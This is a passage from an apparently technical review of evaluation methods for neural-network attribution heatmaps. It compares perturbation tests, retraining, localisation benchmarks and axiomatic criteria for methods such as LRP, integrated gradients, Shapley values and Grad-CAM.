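| SUN397, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012, JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

The order is the same in every row, and the entropy of the heatmap images, another measure of disorder, also favours LRP. However, a blank heatmap would produce the smallest file, and file size also depends on how the software turns scores into colours.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, use a more recent version of the measure that does not need image files. They compute each input's share $s_i$ of the total attribution and take the entropy $-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i$, which is 0 if one input has all the attribution and $\ln n$ if all $n$ inputs have equal shares. For the three-pixel network, ignoring signs, the entropy is 0.87 for sensitivity analysis, 0.82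 for LRP-0, 0.64 for deconvolution and 0 for LRP-α1β0. The LRP-α1β0 heatmap has the lowest possible complexity because the rule leaves out all evidence against the class. Low complexity is therefore an advantage only when the heatmaps being compared are equally faithful.

### Damaged images and retrained networks

The networks in the 2017 experiment were not trained on photographs with squares of coloured noise, so a score may fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the noise has covered nothing important. Samek and colleagues chose the noise deliberately. They call a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want the assumptions of a more realistic fill to bias the result. They acknowledge that the test examines the classifier on images unlike its training data. Accepting such images fits poorly with their explanation for SUN397, where they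 blame unfamiliar images for the failure of sensitivity analysis. A SUN397 photograph is surely closer to the training data than a photograph with 100 squares of noise.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds random masking to a comparison of attribution methods and shows that both the loss of information and the mere presence of isolated altered pixels lower the score. The paper calls this one of the test's most fatal flaws.

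Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50 network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so the original network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

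Their remedy is to remove and retrain (ROAR). They compute heatmaps for all training and test images, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels, train a new network from scratch, and measure how much accuracy falls. They show the advantage of retraining on a small artificial data set in which only 4 of the 16 inputs carry information. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless inputs first. Removing inputs in this order without retraining quickly lowers accuracy, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining accuracy doesn't fall until all 12 useless inputs are gone.

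On three photograph collections, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Squaring the derivatives first, which removes the sign as sensitivity analysis does, made them slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared heatmaps over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the heatmaps across such copies, did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not improve on a single heatmap. Hooker and colleagues tested neither LRP nor deconvolution, so their results don't overturn the 2017 order, but they count against the idea that meeting formal criteria is enough. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) makes this point about integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness but did poorly in a ROAR test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

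ROAR also tests a retrained model, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge is not the one the heatmaps explained. A heatmap that marks the copyright tag on the horse photographs correctly explains the Fisher vector classifier. But a new classifier trained on the same images without the tag can learn to recognise the horse itself, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would then score this correct heatmap poorly. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide a good ranking until all of them are removed.

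Smooth heatmaps have an advantage in ROAR as well. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), blurring one method's heatmaps brought its result level with those of the two best methods. This is probably because a retrained network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. Without retraining, the test may instead overrate noisy heatmaps, because removing scattered pixels disrupts the predictions of a network that wasn't trained on such images.

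*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes a more natural fill for removed pixels to avoid retraining the model. Its method, ROAD, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. ROAD's ranking of the attribution methods was close to the ranking after retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. The test takes much less computation without retraining, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAD also has the bias towards blurry heatmaps.

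### Rankings that change with the test

The choice of fill value can determine which heatmap scores best, even without any unfamiliar images. If we replace pixels of the three-pixel image with its average value, 2, instead of 0, replacing pixel 1 changes nothing because its value is already 2. The order 1, 2, 3 then has an AOPC of only 0.25, and the best order is 2, 1, 3 with 0.5. The fill acts as the reference image, so LRP-0, which measures contributions relative to zero, has an advantage when the fill is also zero.

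Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found similar reversals in a CIFAR-10 network without biases, where gradient × input is equivalent to LRP-0. Gradient × input had the highest AOPC of four attribution methods when the fill was the average colour, but a version of SHAP had the highest when the fill was random colours. Deep Taylor decomposition, whose LRP-α1β0 rule did so well on continuity, was level with sensitivity analysis with the average colour and behind it with random colours.

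The test was also run with the *least* relevant pixels removed first, in which case a good heatmap should keep the score high for as long as possible. This nearly reversed the ranking of the methods. A plain edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition now did best, and gradient × input came last. This is partly because the two leaders give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and filling these with an average colour destroys little. It is also partly because signed methods remove contrary evidence first, which should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99% certain about 59% of the images, which left little room for a rise. On the 1,600 images where its certainty was 80% or less, the signed methods did beat a random removal order.

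Tomsett and colleagues then tested whether the same method scores best from one image to the next. They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The highest value in any version of the test was 0.48, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. So an average over 5,040 images, as in the 2017 experiment, may be a poor guide to which method to trust for one particular photograph. Their results all come from one small network, and they present them as an illustration of what can go wrong.

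A different test can reverse the 2017 ranking of LRP and gradients. In *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations*, Valle, Pimentel and Veloso (2020) change all pixels at once. Each pixel changes in proportion to its relevance, in the direction that most harms the prediction according to the gradient. They find the smallest change that makes the network choose another class, repeat this with the inverted heatmap, and use the difference as the score. Larger scores are better. On VGG-16, the median was 81 for gradients and 41 for LRP-ε with ε = 1. Two details favour gradients. The gradient supplies the direction of every change, and Valle and colleagues multiplied all heatmaps by the image beforehand, which turns the gradient into something close to gradient × input.

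The two results are compatible. Samek and colleagues had noted that gradients describe changes in a very particular direction, whereas their own test looks for regions where almost any change destroys the prediction. The tests therefore differ in the same way that local and global explanations do.

The number of steps also matters. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a later review from Samek's group, fills the removed pixels by inpainting, which continues the surrounding image into the gap, instead of using noise. Integrated gradients produced by far the fastest drop at first and then stalled, so a tester who stops early would rate it more highly than one who continues. The review connects this pattern to adversarial examples, small changes that fool a network without removing the object. It reports that LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, did not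 have this problem. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) addresses the choice of fill.

### Localisation and recent benchmarks

An alternative to damaging images is to check whether a heatmap marks the right object. A common version keeps the heatmap pixels above a threshold and divides their overlap with the object's mask by the total area the two cover. This treats the mask as the correct explanation, but a classifier may use the background. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) reduces this problem by using computer-generated scenes and questions about them, so the experimenters know which objects a correct answer depends on.

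*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, July 2026) demonstrates another weakness of localisation. The study tested heatmaps for its own classifier, which detects AI-generated photographs in product reviews, on 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region. For comparison, it included three maps that ignore the classifier: random scores, a blob in the centre, and the edges of the image. In the table, the pointing game is the share of heatmaps whose highest score lies in the edited region. Pixel precision measures how well the scores separate edited pixels from the others, and relevance mass is the share of positive relevance inside the edited region.

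| Map | Pointing game | Pixel precision | Relevance mass | AOPC minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.075 | 0.170 | 0.168 | – |
| Centre | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.037 |
| Edges | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.015 |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.176 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.119 |
| Kuturin's combined map | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.155 |

In the pointing game, the edge map beat every attribution method that produced usable heatmaps for all 200 photographs. The combined map and occlusion led on the other two measures of localisation. Neither the edge map nor the centre blob clearly beat random scores on AOPC. An edited object often lies near the centre and has strong edges, so a map can locate it without using the classifier. The masks are also inexact, because they show the region that the tool was supposed to change. In the median photograph,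 17.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask.

The AOPC column also has limits. Kuturin and colleagues destroyed regions by blurring them, and their occlusion heatmaps also come from blurring. When they used the average colour instead, with an earlier version of the classifier, the advantage of their own region-based maps over random scores changed sign. That classifier labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no heatmap beat random scores on it, whereas 12 of 17 did with the final classifier. The study did not include LRP.

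Software now makes it easy to run many such tests side by side. Pereira and colleagues count 27 measures in Quantus, a widely used toolkit, including nine for faithfulness to the model. In their own benchmark of 32 tabular data sets, explanation quality did not always rise with the model's accuracy and seemed to depend more on the data. By contrast, Samek and colleagues found in 2017 that the AOPC of a network's heatmaps rose with its accuracy as it trained on CIFAR-10. They suggested that heatmaps could help to judge a network without labelled test images, but they tested only one network and left a thorough study to future research.

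## Later methods judged by the same criteria

In 2017, Samek and colleagues compared three ways of computing a heatmap. Four others have since become common: integrated gradients, Shapley values, Grad-CAM, and LRP for transformers, the type of network behind large language models and many recent image classifiers. The paper tested none of these four, but one can judge them by the same criteria.

### Integrated gradients

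Gradient × input uses the derivative at the image itself, which misleads if the score has levelled off. Suppose a pixel raises the score only up to a limit, $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so gradient × input gives the pixel nothing, although the whole score of 1 comes from it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the derivative along the straight line from a reference image $\tilde{x}$ to the image:

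$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x})\bigr)\, dt .$$

In the example with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct score of 1. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 gradient computations.

The scores from integrated gradients add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, so the method is global, signed and suitable for aggregation, relative to the reference. A pixel that equals the reference gets zero whatever the network does with it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives the example of a blackbird and a black reference, where the black feathers always get zero. The method is also image-specific, and it passes the weight-randomisation test if one compares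 signed scores.

Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can violate continuity in a network with ReLUs, using the function $|x_1 - x_2|$ and a black reference. The derivative for pixel 1 is −1 along the whole path to (1, 1.001) and 1 along the whole path to (1, 0.999), so the pixel's score jumps from −1 to 1. The heatmap for the maximum of two numbers also jumps, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01), exactly as with gradient × input.

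The black reference causes this jump. The larger of the two numbers switches at the line $x_1 = x_2$, which passes through (0, 0), so the path to each image lies entirely on one side of the line. From the reference (0.5, 0), the paths to (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) both run almost entirely through the region where $x_1$ is larger. The heatmaps are then (0.51, 0) and (0.49, 0.02), and the ratio of the change in the heatmap to the change in the input drops from 143 to 2.8. Integrated gradients can jump only at images whose path runs along such a boundary for part of its length, though they can change steeply elsewhere.

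If the gradient changes gradually, a pixel's score cannot jump. Let $M$ be the largest derivative for a pixel, let $L$ limit how fast the gradient changes, and let pixel values run from 0 to 1. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the pixel's score then changes by at most $(M + L/2)$ times the distance between two images. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that networks with the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU, such as the vision transformer ViT-Base, meet the condition on the gradient, while ResNet101 does not. Nobody can compute the exact constants for a deep network, so the theorem guarantees continuity but gives no useful limit on how fast the score can change.

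Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, replace every ReLU with a smooth approximation, $\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$. They show that as α grows, the heatmap of the smoothed network approaches that of the ReLU network, provided the path doesn't run along a boundary. The theorem covers small changes to the model, so it doesn't show that the heatmap is continuous in the image. Without the condition on the path, the result can fail. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 1) with a black reference, the derivatives don't exist anywhere on the path, so the ReLU network has no heatmap to approach.

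### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Applied to images, the players are pixels or patches. One starts from an image in which every pixel is absent, adds the pixels one at a time, and records how much each changes the score. The Shapley value is a pixel's average change over all possible orders:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\, \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr) .$$

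Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ pixels, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the pixels in $S$ are present.

For the three-pixel network from the introduction, with black for absent pixels, the values are 6.5, 0.5 and −3. Integrated gradients from black give 8, −1 and −3. Both sets add up to the score of 4, but pixel 2 counts for the class in the first set and against it in the second. Adding pixel 2 to a black image raises the score from 0 to 3, while adding it after the other two pixels lowers the score from 5 to 4. Integrated gradients brighten all three pixels together and never evaluate the images in which pixel 2 raises the score.

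With a fixed reference, Shapley values are continuous whenever $f$ is, because they are weighted sums of its outputs. For the maximum of two numbers at (1.01, 1), they are (0.51, 0.50), the same as LRP-α1β0 gave for the tutorial's network. The continuity ratio is 1.4. *On the robustness of removal-based feature attributions* gives the general bounds.

Image specificity depends on what "absent" means. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal version, which fills absent pixels from a reference distribution regardless of the rest of the image, from a conditional version, which averages over values that are plausible given the pixels present. The two agree in general only if the pixels are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not. Suppose a classifier of two-pixel images computes $f(x) = x_1$, and the two pixels always share the same value, which averages zero across images. For an image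 with the value 1, the marginal version gives (1, 0). The conditional version gives (½, ½), marking pixel 2 even though the classifier ignores it, because pixel 1 can be inferred from pixel 2.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact result needs the score for every subset of patches, which takes about a million model runs for 20 patches and $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ for 49. Practitioners sample subsets instead, so repeating the method on the same image gives a slightly different heatmap.

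### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer. Such a layer contains many maps $A^k$, each of which records where in the image one filter responded. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the score over the $Z$ positions of each map, uses the average as a weight for that map, adds up the weighted maps and erases negative values:

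$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad R_p = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Bigr) .$$

The software then enlarges the result to the size of the image.

In the three-pixel network, filter F's map is (3, 0) and filter G's is (0, 2). Their derivatives are (2, 0) and (0, −1), so the weights are 1 and −½. The weighted sum is 3 at the left position and −1 at the right. Grad-CAM's last step changes the −1 to 0, which removes the evidence against the class, so the method fails the criterion of signed evidence.

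Whether Grad-CAM meets the other criteria depends on the layers above the maps. ResNet-50 averages each map over its positions and passes the averages to a single linear layer, so $\alpha_k$ is the output weight of map $k$ divided by $Z$ and is the same for every image. Since the activations are continuous, the heatmap is too. The scores before the last step also add up to $f(x)$ minus the bias. In a network with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, the derivatives can jump, and the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to that total. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu et al., 2020) presents XGrad-CAM, a variant designed to improve conservation and sensitivity.

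Grad-CAM is global in the sense that it multiplies activations by weights, but only on a coarse grid. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 49 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each score covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A filter in that layer also responds to pixels well outside its square. So Grad-CAM can find a scooter but can't show whether the network used the wheel rim or the tyre.

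### LRP in transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between them by attention. For each pair of patches, the network computes a weight and multiplies it by a value from the other patch, then it adds up the products. The usual LRP rules assume fixed weights, but in attention both the weight and the value depend on the image.

Gradient × input counts the product of a weight and a value twice. If a weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, the output is 4, and each factor receives a relevance of 4. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard spread, causes the opposite error. Apart from the effect of a small stabilising constant, halving all its inputs leaves its outputs unchanged, so the products of inputs and derivatives add up to zero and the relevance disappears.

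AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues presented in 2024, corrects both errors. It gives each factor of a product half the relevance, here 2 and 2, and passes relevance through normalisation unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses the same pass-through rule for activation functions. It adds that early transformer versions applied LRP only inside the attention blocks and skipped the layers between them. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes the attention-aware method in one backward pass,

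$$R = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla} f(x),$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is a gradient with altered rules at the nonlinearities, attention and normalisation.

Later work has extended LRP. DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), attaches rules to the elementary operations that the software records for computing gradients, so new architectures don't need their own rules. If an operation lacks a value it needs, the algorithm stores the step and completes it later. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies position as missing from the method. A transformer adds a position vector to each patch, and relevance assigned to this vector does not appear in a heatmap of the pixels alone.

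AttnLRP heatmaps are global and signed by construction. They are image-specific in that activations enter every step, although that alone doesn't guarantee that they distinguish between classes. They are only partly aggregable, because biases and position vectors absorb some relevance. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* averages absolute relevance over a data set, which discards the signed total.

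Heatmaps should be more continuous with GELU than with ReLU, because GELU's ratio of output to input, which replaces the slope in LRP, moves smoothly between 0 and 1 instead of switching. But smooth functions can still be steep. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* also documents disagreement between LRP and the removal of single inputs, so a continuous heatmap may still be a poor guide to the effect of removing an input.

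The table lists the verdicts. An asterisk marks those based on the formula or a small example, with no published proof or experiment cited here.

| Criterion | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Grad-CAM | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Yes, from the reference | Yes, from the reference | Yes, on a coarse grid* | Yes* |
| Continuous | With smooth activations; can jump with ReLUs | Yes, with a fixed reference | Depends on the upper layers* | Yes, with smooth activations* |
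| Image-specific | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes* |
| Signed evidence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes* |
| Aggregable | Yes | Yes | No | In part* |

### A second list from 2017

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justified integrated gradients with a list of their own, whose entries they called axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues state six:

- *Sensitivity (a)*: if the image and the reference differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a non-zero score.
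- *Implementation invariance*: the heatmap depends only on the function, not on how a network computes it.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$.
- *Linearity*: the heatmap for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their heatmaps.
- *Sensitivity (b)*, or *dummy*: a pixel that never affects the output gets zero.
- *Symmetry*: two pixels that are interchangeable in the function get equal scores if they have equal values in the image and in the reference.

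"Sensitivity" here means almost the opposite of what it means in "sensitivity analysis". For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, sensitivity analysis assigns zero to the only pixel the function depends on, so it fails sensitivity (a).

Each group's own method did best on the list it published, but the two lists overlap at completeness. Completeness covers much of what Samek and colleagues wanted from globality, aggregation and an explicit relation to the output. It also forces some pixel scores to be negative whenever the model's output is lower for the image than for the reference. But the axioms don't include continuity, and integrated gradients satisfy all six even though their attributions are discontinuous for $|x_1 - x_2|$. Samek and colleagues' list omits linearity and implementation invariance, and LRP-α1β0 has neither property.

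Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued that any method satisfying implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness must integrate gradients along some path, and that adding symmetry leaves only the straight path. Lundstrom and colleagues found a gap in this argument. It relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall as demand rises, but a classifier's score can fall as an input increases.

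Their counterexample uses $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and the image (1, 0). A path from (0, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 0) gives the two pixels scores of 1 and −1. This method satisfies the four axioms, but no average over paths that only move towards the image can produce a negative score for this function. The claim does hold with an extra axiom, which forbids negative pixel scores when no step towards the image can lower $f$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved that each of four different sets of axioms uniquely determines integrated gradients.

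### Two networks for one function

Implementation invariance separates LRP from gradients more sharply than any other axiom. Take the function $f(x) = x_1$ for non-negative pixel values. Network A computes it with one hidden neuron, $\max(0, x_1)$. Network B uses two:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2), \qquad f(x) = h_1 - h_2 .$$

Pixel 2 enters both neurons of network B, and its contributions cancel at the output. For the image (1, 3), the neurons have the values 4 and 3, and both networks return 1.

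| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients from black, LRP-0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0.25, 0 | 0.40, 0.08 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 |

LRP-α1β0 ignores the negative contribution of $h_2$ at the output and sends all the relevance to $h_1$. There, pixel 2 supplied 3 of the 4 units, so it receives three quarters of the relevance. The correction that would have cancelled it arrives through $h_2$, which gets nothing. The heatmap ranks a pixel with no effect on the output above the only pixel that has one, so the rule violates the dummy axiom as well. (For LRP-α2β1, the table assumes that a neuron with only positive contributions passes on exactly its own relevance.)

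LRP-0 explains both networks correctly because it keeps the cancelling terms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repeat the common statement that LRP lacks implementation invariance. This is true of some LRP rules, but LRP-0 has the property wherever it equals gradient × input.

The problem recurs in transformers, even without ReLUs. If a network multiplies three quantities as $(ab)c$, AttnLRP's halving rule gives $c$ half of the relevance and $a$ and $b$ a quarter each. If the network computes the same product as $a(bc)$, $a$ gets the half instead.

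People usually read a heatmap as a statement about the prediction, and for that purpose the 0.75 is wrong. One could argue that a heatmap should describe the network as well as the function it computes, since network B does process pixel 2 and an engineer who wants to simplify the network might want to know that.

The example of the maximum of two numbers showed that gradient × input is independent of the implementation but discontinuous. It also showed that LRP-α1β0 is continuous but depends on the implementation. Marginal Shapley values with a fixed reference are complete, continuous and independent of the implementation, but they require so much computation that they have not replaced the other methods for single pixels.

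### When a complete heatmap is no better than a guess

People often consult a heatmap to learn what would happen if the input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; *PNAS*, 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP (an implementation of Shapley values), can fail entirely at this.

One pixel is enough to see the problem. Let its value run from 0 to 2, with an actual value of 1 and a reference of 0. Three small ReLU networks compute

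$$f_A = x, \qquad f_B = 4x - 6\max(0, x - \tfrac12), \qquad f_C = 2x - 2\max(0, x - \tfrac12) .$$

All three functions return 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual value, so completeness requires the pixel's score to be 1 in each. Any conservative LRP rule also gives a score of 1 in each, because there is only one pixel to receive the relevance. Yet brightening the pixel raises the first output, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged, as the derivatives of 1, −2 and 0 correctly indicate.

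Linearity extends the example to many pixels. If a model is a sum of single-pixel functions, each pixel's score must equal the score it would get from its own function alone, and the same ambiguity can occur in every term.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a statistical test. She looks at the heatmap and decides whether the output rises or falls as the pixel brightens. Suppose a score of 1 leads her to answer "falls" with probability $p$. She is then right about $f_A$ with probability $1 - p$ and about $f_B$ with probability $p$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the heatmap and answered "falls" with a fixed probability. The theorem shows that this happens for every pair of local behaviours, as long as the reference lies outside the neighbourhood and the class of models can represent enough piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of ordinary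 size can.

Conversely, models that behave identically near the image can have different attributions. Lowering $f_A$ by 5 at the reference, while leaving it unchanged near 1, raises the pixel's score from 1 to 6. A user might mistake the larger score for a stronger local effect.

Researchers do make such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. The theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average over a class of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard tabular and image data sets, which suggests that the problem is not limited to rare worst-case models.

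They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Two evaluations are enough for the three networks above. At 0.9 and 1.1, $f_A$ returns 0.9 and 1.1, $f_B$ returns 1.2 and 0.8, and $f_C$ returns 1 both times. For questions about very small changes, the gradient also works.

The theorem still allows complete heatmaps to be right about some things. When $f$ is a sum of single-pixel functions, a complete and linear method gives each pixel a score equal to how much $f$ would fall if that pixel took its reference value. The score gives no information about the local behaviour of $f$. This is the same difference as between global and local heatmaps, and the danger is in reading one as the other. Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem is about what follows from that. Sarpong and Commey therefore misdescribe the result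 when they write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

### Whether axioms can choose a method

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, raise a different objection: the axioms leave too little freedom. They show that if a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, its heatmap for a smooth model is

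$$R = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - \tilde{x}) + \text{remainder}$$

for any point $x_0$. Under a further condition, the remainder is at most $\tfrac12 K n M$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $M$ measures how strongly $f$ curves. The condition is that the heatmap changes by at most $K$ times the largest change in the function's output. For nearly linear models, all such methods resemble gradient × input, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau suspect that they inherit its faults, such as behaving like an edge detector.

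The bound is too loose to establish this for photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the remainder can be very large unless the model is almost linear. The extra condition also excludes integrated gradients. The function $0.001 \sin(10^6 (x_1 - x_2))$ never exceeds 0.001 in size, but integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give its two inputs attributions of 1,000 and −1,000. Shapley values with a fixed reference meet the condition because they combine a finite number of outputs.

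As an alternative, Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They first decide how to explain the simplest functions, those that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and then build every other model out of such boxes. Depending on the choice made for a box, they recover several existing methods. Their introductory choice gives, for two pixels between 0 and 1,

$$R_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy, \qquad R_2 = \int_0^1 f(y, x_2)\, dy .$$

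For $f(x) = x_1$, pixel 2 gets ½ although the function ignores it. Each pixel's score also depends only on that pixel's value, so it is the same in every image where the pixel has that value. This is a serious failure of image specificity. Other choices for the boxes avoid this, but then we have to argue again about which properties are desirable, this time for the boxes.

Axioms have some advantages over experiments. Sarpong and Commey point out that a statement such as "integrated gradients are complete" is a theorem about the method, so it holds on every data set. Rankings from region perturbation, by contrast, changed with the size of the squares and the colour of the fill. Algebra can also show that two methods are equivalent, such as LRP-0 and gradient × input, which nobody would discover by looking at heatmaps. However, the proofs apply to exact formulas, which software approximates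 with samples and sums. *Do Explanations Explain* (2022) therefore tests axioms by experiment, using input features generated to have a prescribed effect on the network's output.

Axioms also help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, which explanation is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers, so choosing a method means choosing axioms. They want authors to report the assumptions behind a heatmap and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

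Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare Shapley values and integrated gradients on the function $x_1^{100} x_2$ at the point (2, 2), with a baseline of zero. Shapley values split the output equally because removing either input reduces it to zero. Integrated gradients give the first input 100/101 of the output because it enters the product 100 times. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the integrated gradients division fairer, but someone who cares about the effect of removing inputs has good reason to prefer Shapley values. They concede that a single best method is unlikely to exist. In cost sharing, where the axioms originated, mathematicians have proved that no method can have every desirable property.
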